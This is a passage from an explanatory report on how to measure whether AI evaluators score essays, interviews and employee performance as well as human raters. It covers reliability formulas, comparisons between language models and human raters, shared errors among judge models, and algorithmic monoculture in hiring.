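For two supervisors and a single-rater reliability of 0.52, the formula gives 2 × 0.52 ÷ 1.52 = 0.68. It works because averaging keeps the 52% of the variance that raters share and divides the other 48% by the number of raters. With two raters, that leaves 52 ÷ (52 + 24), which is also 0.68.

The next table uses the same independent AI, whose correlation with the shared part is 0.83. The last two columns give the correlations we would expect with the panel's average.

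| Supervisors in the panel | Reliability of their average | Ceiling | The AI | One supervisor from outside the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The AI's correlation with human ratings rises from 0.60 for a single supervisor to 0.76 for a panel of five, although the AI's scores stay the same. A vendor could truthfully report the 0.76 alongside the 0.52 correlation between two supervisors, and so lead buyers to overestimate the AI's advantage over a supervisor. The fair comparison is with 0.66, the correlation between another supervisor and the same panel.

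That supervisor must come from outside the panel. A panel member's rating would correlate with the panel's average at 0.78, because that rating makes up a fifth of the average. Comparing the AI with panel members would therefore favour the human raters.

In the table, the average of two supervisors' ratings has a ceiling of 0.83, which is also its correlation with the shared part. The AI's score is therefore about as good a measure of the shared part as that average.

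The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters are about equally good and make independent errors. If two supervisors discuss an employee before rating, or both rely on the same rumour, adding the second rating improves the average by less than the formula predicts.

#### Estimating a large panel from two raters

In a simulation by Loukina and colleagues, a stable estimate of how good a program was required at least ten extra ratings of each response, which few organisations can pay for. Loukina and colleagues instead recommend proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which uses two ratings to estimate how well a program predicts the average rating of an unlimited panel.

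Here is the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose the human scores have a variance of 1, and two raters' scores correlate at 0.65.

1. The shared part has a variance of 0.65, and each rater's error has a variance of 0.35.
2. The average squared difference between the AI's scores and one rater's is 0.48.
3. Since 0.35 of that is the rater's own error, the AI's average squared difference from the shared part is 0.13.
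4. Giving everyone the average score would have produced a squared difference of 0.65.
5. The AI has removed (0.65 − 0.13) ÷ 0.65 of this, so its PRMSE is 0.80.

The same calculation for a second human rater gives (0.65 − 0.35) ÷ 0.65 = 0.46. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) proposes this comparison between AI that grades schoolwork and a second human rater.

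In the simulation, Loukina and colleagues got a PRMSE between 0.76 and 0.82 for one program, whichever raters they used. The correct value was 0.80. Without the correction for rater error, the equivalent measure ranged from 0.43 to 0.71.

Unlike a correlation, PRMSE falls when a program is too lenient or its scores are too spread out. Scores from the worst programs in the simulation still correlated with the true scores at 0.71, but their errors were so large that giving every response the average score would have been about as accurate.

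Loukina and colleagues recommend having two people score at least 1,000 responses, or perhaps 500 if the raters agree well. With too few, the estimate can exceed 1, and one in the simulation reached about 1.6. This sample size requirement rules out the method for appraisals at most companies. The method also requires rater errors to be random, which an exam board can arrange by giving each marker a random selection of essays. A company can't easily do the same when each supervisor rates a separate team. Even with enough data, no pass mark is widely accepted, according to Casabianca et al., who studied the measure for an English test.

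### Experts and outcomes

Expert consensus can mean an average of independent scores or a single score the experts agree on after discussion. The panel formulas apply if it is an average, as in the experiment with taped job performances.

Discussion lets experts correct a misread line or explain something that others missed. But a confident member can sway the rest, and the group produces only one score, so we can't tell how reliable it is unless a second group scores the same work. If the experts read only the files that the AI read, they will also lack any information missing from those files.

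Judging an AI evaluator against an outcome that isn't a rating avoids raters' errors. Rilke and Sliwka compared GPT-5-mini's scores with the number of images typed correctly. If they had used supervisors' ratings instead, GPT-5-mini would have looked worse because it didn't inflate its scores when a bonus was at stake, as the supervisors did.

Most jobs have no such count, and the available outcomes can be unfair or incomplete. Sales depend on the territory as well as the salesperson, and they don't reflect time spent helping colleagues. For job interviews, later performance can be measured only for people who were hired, so the data usually leave out the applicants whom the interviewer scored lowest.

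Chance also affects outcomes, so the ceiling formula applies to them. If sales in one quarter correlate at 0.50 with sales in the next, even a perfect measure of lasting sales ability would correlate at only 0.71 with a single quarter's sales.

### People who saw the same material

The figures of 0.52 and 0.65 for supervisors are the wrong standard for essay scoring, because markers read the same words and should agree more than supervisors do. Loukina and colleagues report correlations between markers of 0.63 to 0.85, depending on the question, in the collection of competition essays that Sunkavalli also drew on.

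An essay-scoring AI that correlated at 0.60 with one marker would therefore beat the classic figure for supervisors but fall short of human markers on every question in that collection. Its correlation should be compared only with the correlation between two people who marked the same essays with the same scoring guide. Using the same essays also avoids the problem of range restriction, because a narrow range of essay quality lowers both correlations.

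If the AI reads the transcript of a recorded interview and the human raters watch the video, a difference between their scores could come from the judge or from the material. Having some people rate the transcript would separate the two. If they agree with the AI but not with the people who watched the video, the transcript probably lacks something that affects human ratings, which could be evidence of skill or the applicant's looks.

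For annual appraisals, an employer may want to know whether the AI judges a given set of records as well as a person would, or whether replacing supervisors with the AI would give better ratings. For the first question, the person should read the same records as the AI. For the second, the AI and the supervisors should each use whatever information they would normally have. Dana's supervisors know things that aren't in the records, and hiding that knowledge would make the test too easy for the AI. The employer should then compare both sets of ratings with a third standard, such as measured output or the judgment of people who followed Dana's whole job.

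### Whether matching human raters is good enough

Loukina and colleagues mention a common test for scoring software, which is whether it agrees with a human rater as well as a second human does. The case for accepting software that passes could go like this:

1. Employers and schools already act on scores from a single human rater.
2. Those scores are unreliable, since another rater would often give a different one.
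3. The AI evaluator agrees with human raters at least as well as they agree with one another.
4. A replacement is good enough if it does the job as well as what it replaces.
5. The AI evaluator is therefore good enough to replace a human rater.

This is a good answer to anyone who rejects an AI merely because it disagrees with supervisors. No supervisor could pass that test either.

The argument is weakest where it infers from an AI's agreement with human raters that it evaluates people as well as they do. The raters' unreliability doesn't strengthen this inference, and it lowers the standard the AI has to meet. If two raters' scores correlate at only 0.40, an AI can match a rater by correlating at √0.40 ≈ 0.63 with what the raters' scores have in common. An employer who learned this might reasonably decide to improve its human ratings before automating them.

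#### Agreement without validity

Two raters can agree with a third equally well for different reasons. A human marker may recognise a good argument, while a program may have learned that good essays tend to be long. Both could correlate at 0.60 with another marker. If students then discovered that the program gives longer essays higher scores, its scores would become less accurate, but the human marker's might not.

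Nobody has proved that most supervisors' ratings are valid, so defenders of the AI can fairly argue that software shouldn't be held to a higher standard. That argument supports testing both against an outcome, or against work with known strengths and weaknesses, but it doesn't make agreement a substitute for those tests.

#### Bias against particular groups

An overall correlation can hide large unfairness toward a small group. Suppose a tenth of employees write in a second language, and the AI marks them down by half a standard deviation for no good reason. If the supervisors rate both groups equally on average, the AI's correlation with their ratings falls only from 0.60 to 0.59. But if the top quarter of scores earn a bonus, these employees' chance of getting one falls from 25% to about 13%.

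Human raters may be just as biased against the same people, or more so, and in that case the AI could be an improvement. To find out, the employer has to compare how much the AI and the human raters each underrate each group. Supervisors' ratings can't be the standard for this comparison, because an AI that copied the supervisors' bias would appear unbiased.

#### Knowledge that only one rater has

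An AI could perfectly match the part of a rating that different raters share and still miss what only Dana's logistics supervisor knows about her, such as how she kept the warehouse running during the strike. An employer might accept this loss, since the part unique to one rater also contains leniency and grudges.

One compromise is to have supervisors write down such events for the AI to read. This restores some of the lost knowledge, but it also gives the AI the supervisors' opinions, so agreement between the AI and the supervisors is no longer independent evidence.

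The argument is therefore strongest for essays, because markers have no private knowledge of the writer, two people can easily score the same work, and a school can check groups separately. The argument is weakest for annual appraisals, where most of these conditions don't hold.

### Professional standards and law

Neither professional standards nor the law requires a particular human baseline. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American organisations publish, call for more precise scores when a decision is serious or hard to reverse, and for separate reliability estimates for relevant groups where the samples are large enough. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the people who are to revise the 2014 edition. Under the US government's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, employers should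 show that a selection method is related to the job if it screens out one group much more than another. But the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines are unlawful, and the federal personnel office has removed references to them from its own regulations, according to OPM (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. The EU AI Act classes many systems for recruiting and evaluating workers as high-risk. It will require risk management, suitable data, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy for these systems, but it doesn't define that level by comparison with human raters. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

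## How AI evaluators score against these standards

On written work, the best language models have agreed with outside experts more closely than averaged human ratings did. Models have mostly done worse than a second trained essay marker, although including a few scored examples in the prompt can reverse that. Researchers have hardly any evidence on whether a language model's scores predict later job performance. Most of what they know about this comes from older models trained on human ratings.

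### Expert consensus

Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *From Text to Insight*, collected ratings of 744 pieces of knowledge work from people and from several language models, including GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They compared both sets of ratings with the consensus of outside experts. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with that consensus, and the averaged human ratings had a correlation of 0.50. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best model would rank two randomly chosen pieces differently from the experts about 29% of the time, and the averaged human raters would do so about 33% of the time.

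Random errors by the experts can't explain the gap, because they lower both correlations by the same proportion. Adding more raters of the same kind might not close it either. By the ceiling formula, extra raters can raise the 0.50 to at most 0.50 ÷ √(reliability of the averaged ratings). If that reliability was 0.80, the limit is 0.56. Even an unlimited number of raters could reach 0.62 only if the reliability was about 0.65 or lower.

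The 0.62 slightly overstates how well the models do, since it is the highest of several results. An employer choosing a model in advance might have picked a worse one. The comparison also depends on who the ordinary raters were, because people who know little about the work are easier to beat than experienced supervisors.

The experts came from outside the group of raters, so the human raters didn't have the unfair advantage a panel member has when compared with a panel that includes them. A bigger concern is that experts and models may both reward fluent, well-organised writing, even when the idea behind it wouldn't work. This shared preference would raise the models' correlation with the experts without making the models' scores more valid. Researchers could test for it by rewriting the weaker pieces in polished prose and checking whether the experts and the models both raise their scores.

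An earlier preprint with the same title, *From Text to Insight* (2024), tested only GPT-4 and compared its combined ratings with averaged human ratings. The two correlated strongly, but this comparison can't show that a model is better than the human average, because that average is the standard. The later paper added outside experts as a separate standard, so a model could score better than the human raters.

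The preprint also concluded that language models, like people, are prone to the halo effect. Li and colleagues tested more models and found that the effect varies by model. GPT-4 showed a 35.6% decline in their halo test, while newer models were barely affected. However, a model that resists a misleading impression may still fail to judge each quality separately.

### A second trained rater

Two trained raters had scored each of Sunkavalli's English essays. This allowed a planned test of accuracy, which was whether a model's typical error would be smaller than the typical difference between the two people:

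| Essay set | Best model's typical error | Typical difference between the two raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

(The sets use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.)

The best of 11 models beat the human benchmark on one of four sets. Sunkavalli hadn't decided in advance how many sets a model had to win, but counted this as a failure for the models. That seems right, especially since picking the best of 11 already favours them.

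The models look better if we ignore severity and compare correlations. Depending on the set, the best models correlated with one of the raters at 0.51 to 0.69, while the two raters correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77. On set 8, the best model correlated more closely with the first rater (0.69) than the second rater did (0.62).

Most of the best model's error on set 7 came from severity. Every model's average score on that set was below the raters' average by at least 23.9% of the score range, or 2.9 points on a 12-point range. That gap accounts for at least about two-thirds of the best model's squared error (2.87² ÷ 3.54² = 0.66). Adding a constant to its scores would have reduced its typical error to 2.1 points or less, not far above the 1.88 points between two human raters. Qwen3-32B, the best model on set 8, averaged only 1.1% of the range below the raters on that set, but 31.6%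 below them on set 7.

Severe scoring does the most harm when a school uses a pass mark. On set 1, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6 and the second rater's scores as the standard, the first rater wrongly failed 4% of all essays. Without correction, the models wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%. A school could reasonably use some of these models to rank its students, but not to pass or fail them.

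#### Adding three examples

Sunkavalli gave the models a scoring guide but no scored essays. Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026) used the same collection in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*. They gave Llama 4 Maverick a weak, a middling and a strong essay as examples, with their human scores, and had it score each quality in a separate call.

They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalises large differences much more than small ones. These are averages over the separate qualities, calculated from the published figures:

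| Essay set | Two trained raters | Llama 4 with examples | Llama 4 without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

On both sets, the model agreed with human scores more than the two raters agreed with each other when it was given examples, and less when it wasn't. Llama 4 Maverick was also the harshest of Sunkavalli's models on set 7, where its scores were lower than the raters' by an average of 38.9% of the score range. The two studies also scored the essays differently, so the examples don't account for the whole gap between their results, but nothing else differs in the table's comparison.

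The model's lead on set 7 may not be real. If its scores were compared with both raters' combined scores, it should be judged against a third person compared with the same combined scores, as with the panels in the previous section. If kappa is treated as a correlation, that person would reach about 0.67 on set 7 and 0.59 on set 8, so the model would do worse than the person on set 7 but still do better on set 8.

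### Interviews for healthcare courses

Huynh and colleagues designed their method for a harder task, scoring the multiple mini-interviews that some universities use to choose healthcare students. These interviews are a series of short questions about difficult situations. One question in the study was about a friend who had lost a parent and left a gathering in anger. Human assessors had scored 1,001 recorded answers to four such questions from 1 to 7 on qualities such as empathy.

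Their method uses ten calls per answer. One call removes filler words from the transcript, and then nine others each score one quality, with three scored examples for that quality. On the question about the grieving friend, a single prompt without examples reached a kappa of 0.22. Three examples raised it to 0.36, and separate calls on the cleaned transcript raised it to 0.53. They developed the prompts on an earlier Llama model, which may have favoured Llama 4 when they compared four newer ones:

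| | Agreement with human scores (kappa) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 1.28 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.47 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.43 | 1.25 |
| Same average score for everyone | 0.00 | about 1.10 |

(The last row is a calculation from the published spread of the human scores.)

Llama 4 and Gemini are almost tied on kappa, but Gemini had a larger squared error than a program that gives every candidate the average score, and so did GPT-5. The two measures can disagree because kappa compares a model's squared error with the error from pairing the human and model scores at random. This random error is larger when a model's scores are widely spread or far from the human average, so the same squared error yields a higher kappa. Gemini's scores must have been one or the other, and a correction based on human scores might make them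 much more accurate.

Even Llama 4's squared error was only about a fifth lower than that of the program that gave everyone the same score. This is partly because the candidates were alike, having already passed an initial screening. The human ratings were 4, 5 or 6 in 85% of cases, which left little variation for any model to predict.

Huynh and colleagues describe the 0.62 as comparable to human experts, but the human agreement they compare it with comes from the essays, where people read the same text as the model. An interview assessor watched a video, while the model had only a transcript. The right comparison would be with the agreement between two assessors scoring the same interviews. The model's 0.62 would be impressive if two assessors agreed at 0.50, but not if they agreed at 0.80.

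By both measures, all four models also did worst on the same question, which was about how a candidate would support a vulnerable person in front of an impatient employee and other customers. Llama 4's kappa was 0.43 on that question and 0.65 to 0.71 on the other three. An employer who checked it on an easier question could badly overestimate how well it would score this one.

### Personality tests

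An AI evaluator can be checked against a personality or intelligence test instead of other raters' opinions of the same performance. *From Tasks to Traits* (2026) did this with 363 people in short online group discussions of the kind used in assessment centres. Software transcribed the discussions and identified each speaker. Gemini 2.0 Flash then estimated each person's intelligence, narcissism and "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness.

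Averaged over several runs, its estimates were very consistent, with reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.92. (If those figures are for an average of four runs, the Spearman–Brown formula puts a single run at about 0.43 to 0.74.) But the estimates had little to do with the test results:

| Trait | Correlation with the test |
|---|---|
| Openness, intelligence | 0.20 |
| Narcissism, extraversion, agreeableness | 0.12 to 0.16 |
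| Emotional stability, conscientiousness | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Even a correlation of 0.20 means the estimates explain only 4% of the variation in test results. This is the clearest case so far of a consistent evaluator with low validity.

Trained human raters read 100 of the transcripts, four raters to each, and for most traits their averaged estimates correlated less with the tests than the model's did. The differences may be due to chance, since a correlation near 0.15 from 363 people has a margin of error of about 0.10 in either direction, and the human ratings covered only part of the sample. A vendor could truthfully say that the model beat a panel of four trained raters, even though it was almost useless for measuring conscientiousness.

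The material probably explains much of this, since a few minutes of group discussion may reveal how talkative someone is but not whether they meet deadlines. A test is also an imperfect standard, because people may describe themselves inaccurately. *From Tasks to Traits* concludes that the estimates are not good enough to be the only basis for selecting people, partly because they differed by gender in a way that could disadvantage some applicants.

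An older study, *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews* (2024), had already found uneven results across traits. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a model trained for the task, using simulated interviews with 685 people. The general-purpose models did as well or better for personality, but their scores were not consistent enough across repeated runs. Averaging several runs helps with consistency but does not fix the unevenness across traits.

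### Role-plays and performance seven months later

The most informative comparison with a later outcome used a trained model. Hickman, Herde and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic scoring of speeded interpersonal assessment center exercises via machine learning*, studied 96 business students who each did 18 three-minute role-plays. In one, an inexperienced colleague was close to burnout and thinking of resigning. The role player rated the student afterwards, and two or three other assessors rated the recording.

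The researchers trained a model for each role-play to predict the assessors' average rating from a transcript of what the student said. They left out one student at a time, trained the model on the other 95, and had it score that student. Seven months later, the students' instructors rated them on their performance, including teamwork and communication.

The same model does better or worse than people depending on the comparison:

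| What the scores are compared with | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors' average for one role-play | 0.41 | 0.38 (agreement between single assessors) |
| Assessors' average for one role-play | 0.41 | about 0.51 (one assessor from outside the panel) |
| Instructors' ratings, using all 18 role-plays | 0.47 | 0.53 (role player) |
| Instructors' ratings, using all 18 role-plays | 0.55 (averaged with the role player) | 0.57 (all assessors) |

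The first row compares the model's agreement with an average of several assessors (0.41) to the agreement between individual assessors (0.38). Hickman and colleagues used it to conclude that the model agreed with the assessors slightly more than a single person did. The second row corrects for the mismatch by comparing both the model and a single person to the average. The assessors' averages had a reliability of about 0.68, so we would expect one more assessor to correlate with them at √0.38 × √0.68, or 0.51, which is clearly higher than the model's 0.41.

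The last row is the basis for saying that a model can replace assessors. Replacing everyone except the role player with the model lowered the correlation with the instructors' ratings only from 0.57 to 0.55. However, the role player alone already reached 0.53, so removing the other assessors without using a model would have lowered the correlation by only 0.04, and the model recovered about half of that.

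The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 96 students. The true correlation for the model alone could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.61, so the model might be much worse than the role player or somewhat better. The instructors' ratings are subject to leniency and halo effects too, but they are a more independent standard than a second opinion on the same recording because they were based on months of other work.

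#### Counting words

One of the simpler models in the study used only the number of words the student spoke. Its overall scores correlated at 0.77 with the assessors' overall ratings, the same correlation as for the model in the table. Agreement with human raters therefore couldn't show whether a program analysed what students said or only counted their words.

Hickman and colleagues guarded against this by checking how closely each model's scores correlated with word count. The assessors' ratings correlated with word count at 0.44 on average. The researchers rejected models with much higher correlations than that and kept one with a correlation of 0.38. An employer who asked only for the correlation with human ratings would have had no reason to prefer that model.

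Disagreement among the assessors also limited what the models could learn. Most types of model did better on role-plays where the assessors agreed more. The model in the table reached 0.73 on the role-play with the highest agreement but only 0.06 on one with poor agreement, so an average over all 18 role-plays hides a large range.

### Scores and job performance

Studies in companies show a large gap between agreeing with human raters and predicting performance:

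| | Correlation with human scores | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hickman, 18 role-plays | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Liff, video interviews | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Audio simulation | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.08 to 0.21 |

The video interviews are the HireVue interviews that Liff and colleagues studied. The audio simulation comes from *Developing and validating automated scoring for an audio constructed response simulation*, a study at a multinational technology company. Experts scored people's interpersonal and decision-making skills from their spoken answers, and a model learned to copy those scores. The researchers then compared the model's scores with supervisors' ratings of current employees.

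If performance follows a bell curve and its correlation with scores is 0.24, about 58% of people with above-average scores will be above-average performers, compared with 50% if the employer had picked at random. At a correlation of 0.08, the figure is between 52% and 53%. Gains this small can still be worthwhile for a company that hires thousands of people. In the audio study, adding the model's scores to the company's existing tests explained an additional 2.8% of the variation in performance ratings.

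The figure for the role-plays is higher partly because there was more material. A model's score for one role-play correlated with the instructors' ratings at only 0.19 on average, close to the results from companies. The role player's rating of one role-play correlated only slightly better, at 0.25. The two correlations reached 0.47 and 0.53 only with 18 role-plays.

An employer can't use these correlations to decide whether to prefer the model to an interviewer, because the meta-analytic figure for structured interviews, 0.35, comes from other jobs and other measures of performance. A fair test would compare the model's and an interviewer's scores with the same people's performance. Rilke and Sliwka made this kind of comparison for a language model in their known-output experiment, and the model did better, but the task was typing out text from images.

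In *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues (2023) combine six studies from real hiring systems, apparently including the audio simulation. They conclude that trained models can score written and spoken answers as accurately and reliably as people, often with better prediction. Many of the researchers worked for companies that sell or use such assessments, as did most of the researchers in the video interview study. Companies have less reason to publish studies in which their software failed, though that doesn't make these results wrong.

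One of the six studies trained algorithms to predict productivity and staff turnover rather than assessors' scores, which avoids copying the assessors' leniency and halo effects. A model trained this way can still pick up other faults. If people in one branch leave because the manager is unpleasant, the model may learn to mark down applicants who resemble those who left.

#### Why there is so little evidence on language models

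The trained models in these studies learned from thousands of human ratings or, in the role-plays, from the ratings of 95 other students. A language model given only a prompt may not predict performance as well. Castleman, Shen and colleagues, in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, point out that few studies measure the validity of language models' decisions about applicants. To do so, researchers need many résumés whose correct ranking they know and that the models didn't see in training.

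Some widely reported results are about AI interviewers, not AI evaluators. *Study shows AI agent interviewers improve hiring retention in customer service jobs* describes an experiment in which some applicants for mostly entry-level jobs in the Philippines spoke to a recruiter and others to a chatbot called Anna AI, which asked about their goals, education and experience. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision using the recordings and transcripts. The better retention is evidence that a chatbot can collect useful information from applicants, but not that a chatbot's scores predict who will stay, because nobody used such scores to hire.

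A direct test would have to be large. If an interviewer's scores correlate with performance at 0.35 and a model's at 0.24, an employer would need to hire about 1,100 people using each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to hire some applicants with low scores and then wait months for the results. By then, the vendor may well have replaced the model.

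## What changes when one AI evaluator rates everyone

Dana might have eight managers over her career. One thinks she is too blunt, and another admires her for it. If each manager's opinion of her typically throws the rating off by 1 point, and the eight errors are independent, the average rating is typically off by about 0.35 points (1 ÷ √8). Now suppose all her employers use the same AI model, which marks her down by 1 point because her reports are terse. All eight ratings are then 1 point too low, and so is their average.

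Using one model for everyone also keeps an employee from losing a promotion because someone else had a more lenient boss. Human supervisors differ widely in leniency and mostly rate separate teams. One version of one model, given the same prompt, applies the same strictness to everyone, so its severity cancels out when an employer compares their scores.

### Three calls or three models

Suppose an employer can afford three AI scores for each piece of work. Sunkavalli's variance components for the Portuguese essays show how much the choice of models matters. The main sources of error in ranking essays are the judge-by-essay component (3,471), which comes from individual models scoring particular essays unusually high or low, and repetition (1,877), which is chance variation between repeated scores.

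Three calls to one model repeat the same particular view, so only the chance part shrinks:

3,471 + 1,877 ÷ 3 ≈ 4,100

Three different models each have their own view, so both parts shrink:

(3,471 + 1,877) ÷ 3 ≈ 1,780

| Scores for each essay | Error variance | Typical error (out of 1,000 points) |
|---|---|---|
| One call to one model | 5,348 | 73 |
| Three calls to one model | 4,097 | 64 |
| Unlimited calls to one model | 3,471 | 59 |
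| One call to each of two models | 2,674 | 52 |
| One call to each of three models | 1,783 | 42 |

Asking two models once each is better than asking one model any number of times. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes a similar limit for models that score other AI systems. With a single judge, adding test questions can't raise reliability above a ceiling, because the judge's own bias for or against a system affects its scores on every question. Likewise, having one model read more of Dana's terse reports won't correct its bias about them.

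Using several models doesn't have to cost more. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models took turns scoring the answers of five AI systems. With five calls per task, a single judge disagreed with the full panel in 51% of trials about which system was best, compared with 20% when the judges took turns.

An employer could copy the method by dividing each employee's work equally among three models. Assigning different employees to different models would be a mistake, because some employees would get a stricter model than others.

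### Errors that every model shares

If all 12 models share a preference, such as one for long essays, Sunkavalli's analysis counts it as essay quality. The table leaves out this kind of error, and adding a thirteenth model with the same preference wouldn't reduce it.

Comparing the models' scores with the human scores gives a rough idea of how large the shared error could be. Suppose the models and the human markers all measure the same quality, with independent errors. The average of three calls to one model has a reliability of 0.77, so it should correlate with the human scores at √0.77 × √(reliability of the human scores). The reliability of the correction websites' scores is unknown, but the least consistent pair of trained raters in the English essays correlated at 0.62. A reliability of 0.62 would give an expected correlation of 0.69, well above the actual correlations of 0.47 to 0.56.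 Random error could explain the whole gap only if the websites' scores had a reliability of about 0.3 to 0.4.

If the reliability was 0.62, about two-fifths of the variation that the models share is unrelated to what human markers share. Counting all of it as error adds about 6,300 to every row of the table. The error variance would then be 8,100 for three models and 10,400 for three calls to one model, a reduction of 22% instead of 56%. This estimate is pessimistic, since some of the variation counted as error may reflect merits that the human markers missed.

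#### Agreement within and between the two groups

*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) compared three models from 2024 with human assessors on 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language. The models agreed with each other much more than with the human assessors.

Noise in the human scores could explain that result, but not why the human assessors also agreed with each other more than with the models. If both groups measured the same thing with only random error, agreement between a person and a model would fall between the agreement among people and the agreement among models. So the groups must have differed consistently, either in how harshly they scored or in what they rewarded. On the use of connecting words, for example, the models' scores were consistently more than a point away from the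 human scores on a ten-point scale.

Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern with newer models on essays by English learners. Four AI judges agreed with one another at 0.38 and with the human scores at only 0.18, while the human raters agreed with one another at 0.50. This is partly because the judges were all more severe. The human scores were in the top two levels 36% of the time, and none of the four judges used those levels more than about 4% of the time. The median of the judges' scores was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge on any of the nine test sets.

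*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested 26 models on Thai bar-exam essays. On three answers that divided the examiners, 22 of the models agreed with the same two examiners against a third. Those 22 included models of every size and from every vendor. The two examiners may well have been right, but a candidate graded by several of these models would almost never have encountered the third examiner's view.

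#### How many independent judges a panel contains

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much independent evidence a panel of judges provides. Their judges chose the better of two chatbot answers, and the researchers knew which choice was correct. For *n* judges, the formula is:

effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

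GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge.

Buying models from different vendors didn't solve the problem of shared errors. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between three of Google's. Smaller open models made very different mistakes, but many more of them. When five of these were added to a panel of six leading models, the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, worse than the three leading models alone. On a second set of comparisons, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel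 did best. An employer therefore has to test a combination of models on work with trusted scores.

### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can lower the average quality of the people hired, even when the algorithm is more accurate than any human evaluator.

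In one model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

An invented example shows how the result arises. Two firms are hiring, and Ada is by far the best of many candidates. A human evaluator ranks her first 50% of the time and otherwise ranks her too low for either firm to hire her. Different human evaluators make mistakes independently. The algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, second 12% of the time, and otherwise too low for either firm to hire her.

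| | First firm hires Ada | Second firm hires Ada | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Only the first firm uses the algorithm | 45% | 35% | 80% |
| Both use the algorithm | 36% | 36% | 72% |

(Here "first" and "second" are only names for the firms, and the percentages average over the two possible hiring orders.)

Each firm does better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, but if both switch, each ends up worse off than at the start. If the firms use separate evaluators, the second may spot Ada after the first has missed her, whereas with a shared list, the firm that hires second can only take the algorithm's next choice.

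Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under two fairly mild conditions, some algorithm creates this trap for any level of human accuracy. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, found that the effect is stronger when there are many firms and applicants.

The theory assumes that human evaluators make independent mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider this implausible because hiring managers tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with foreign accents. If managers share such prejudices, an applicant gains less from meeting a second manager. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper bound on the loss from monoculture in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

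### Evidence from hiring

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about four million applications submitted between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that shared a vendor, pymetrics. Pymetrics scored applicants on how they played online games and reused the results for 330 days. Most employers had their own scoring models, so this was a milder case than one model rating everyone.

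Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the decisions had been independent and each position had rejected the average 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, compared with about 0.02% by the same calculation. These applicants may have chosen more selective positions than average, but the observed figures were also higher than the researchers' baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate.

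Accurate screening would produce some of the excess, since an unsuitable applicant should fail everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, where rejections looked independent. But that experiment used CVs designed to be about equally appealing, which left employers few real differences to agree about. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that real applicants get independent decisions when employers don't share a vendor.

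The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But an applicant would have needed about 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

#### Interviews and jobs

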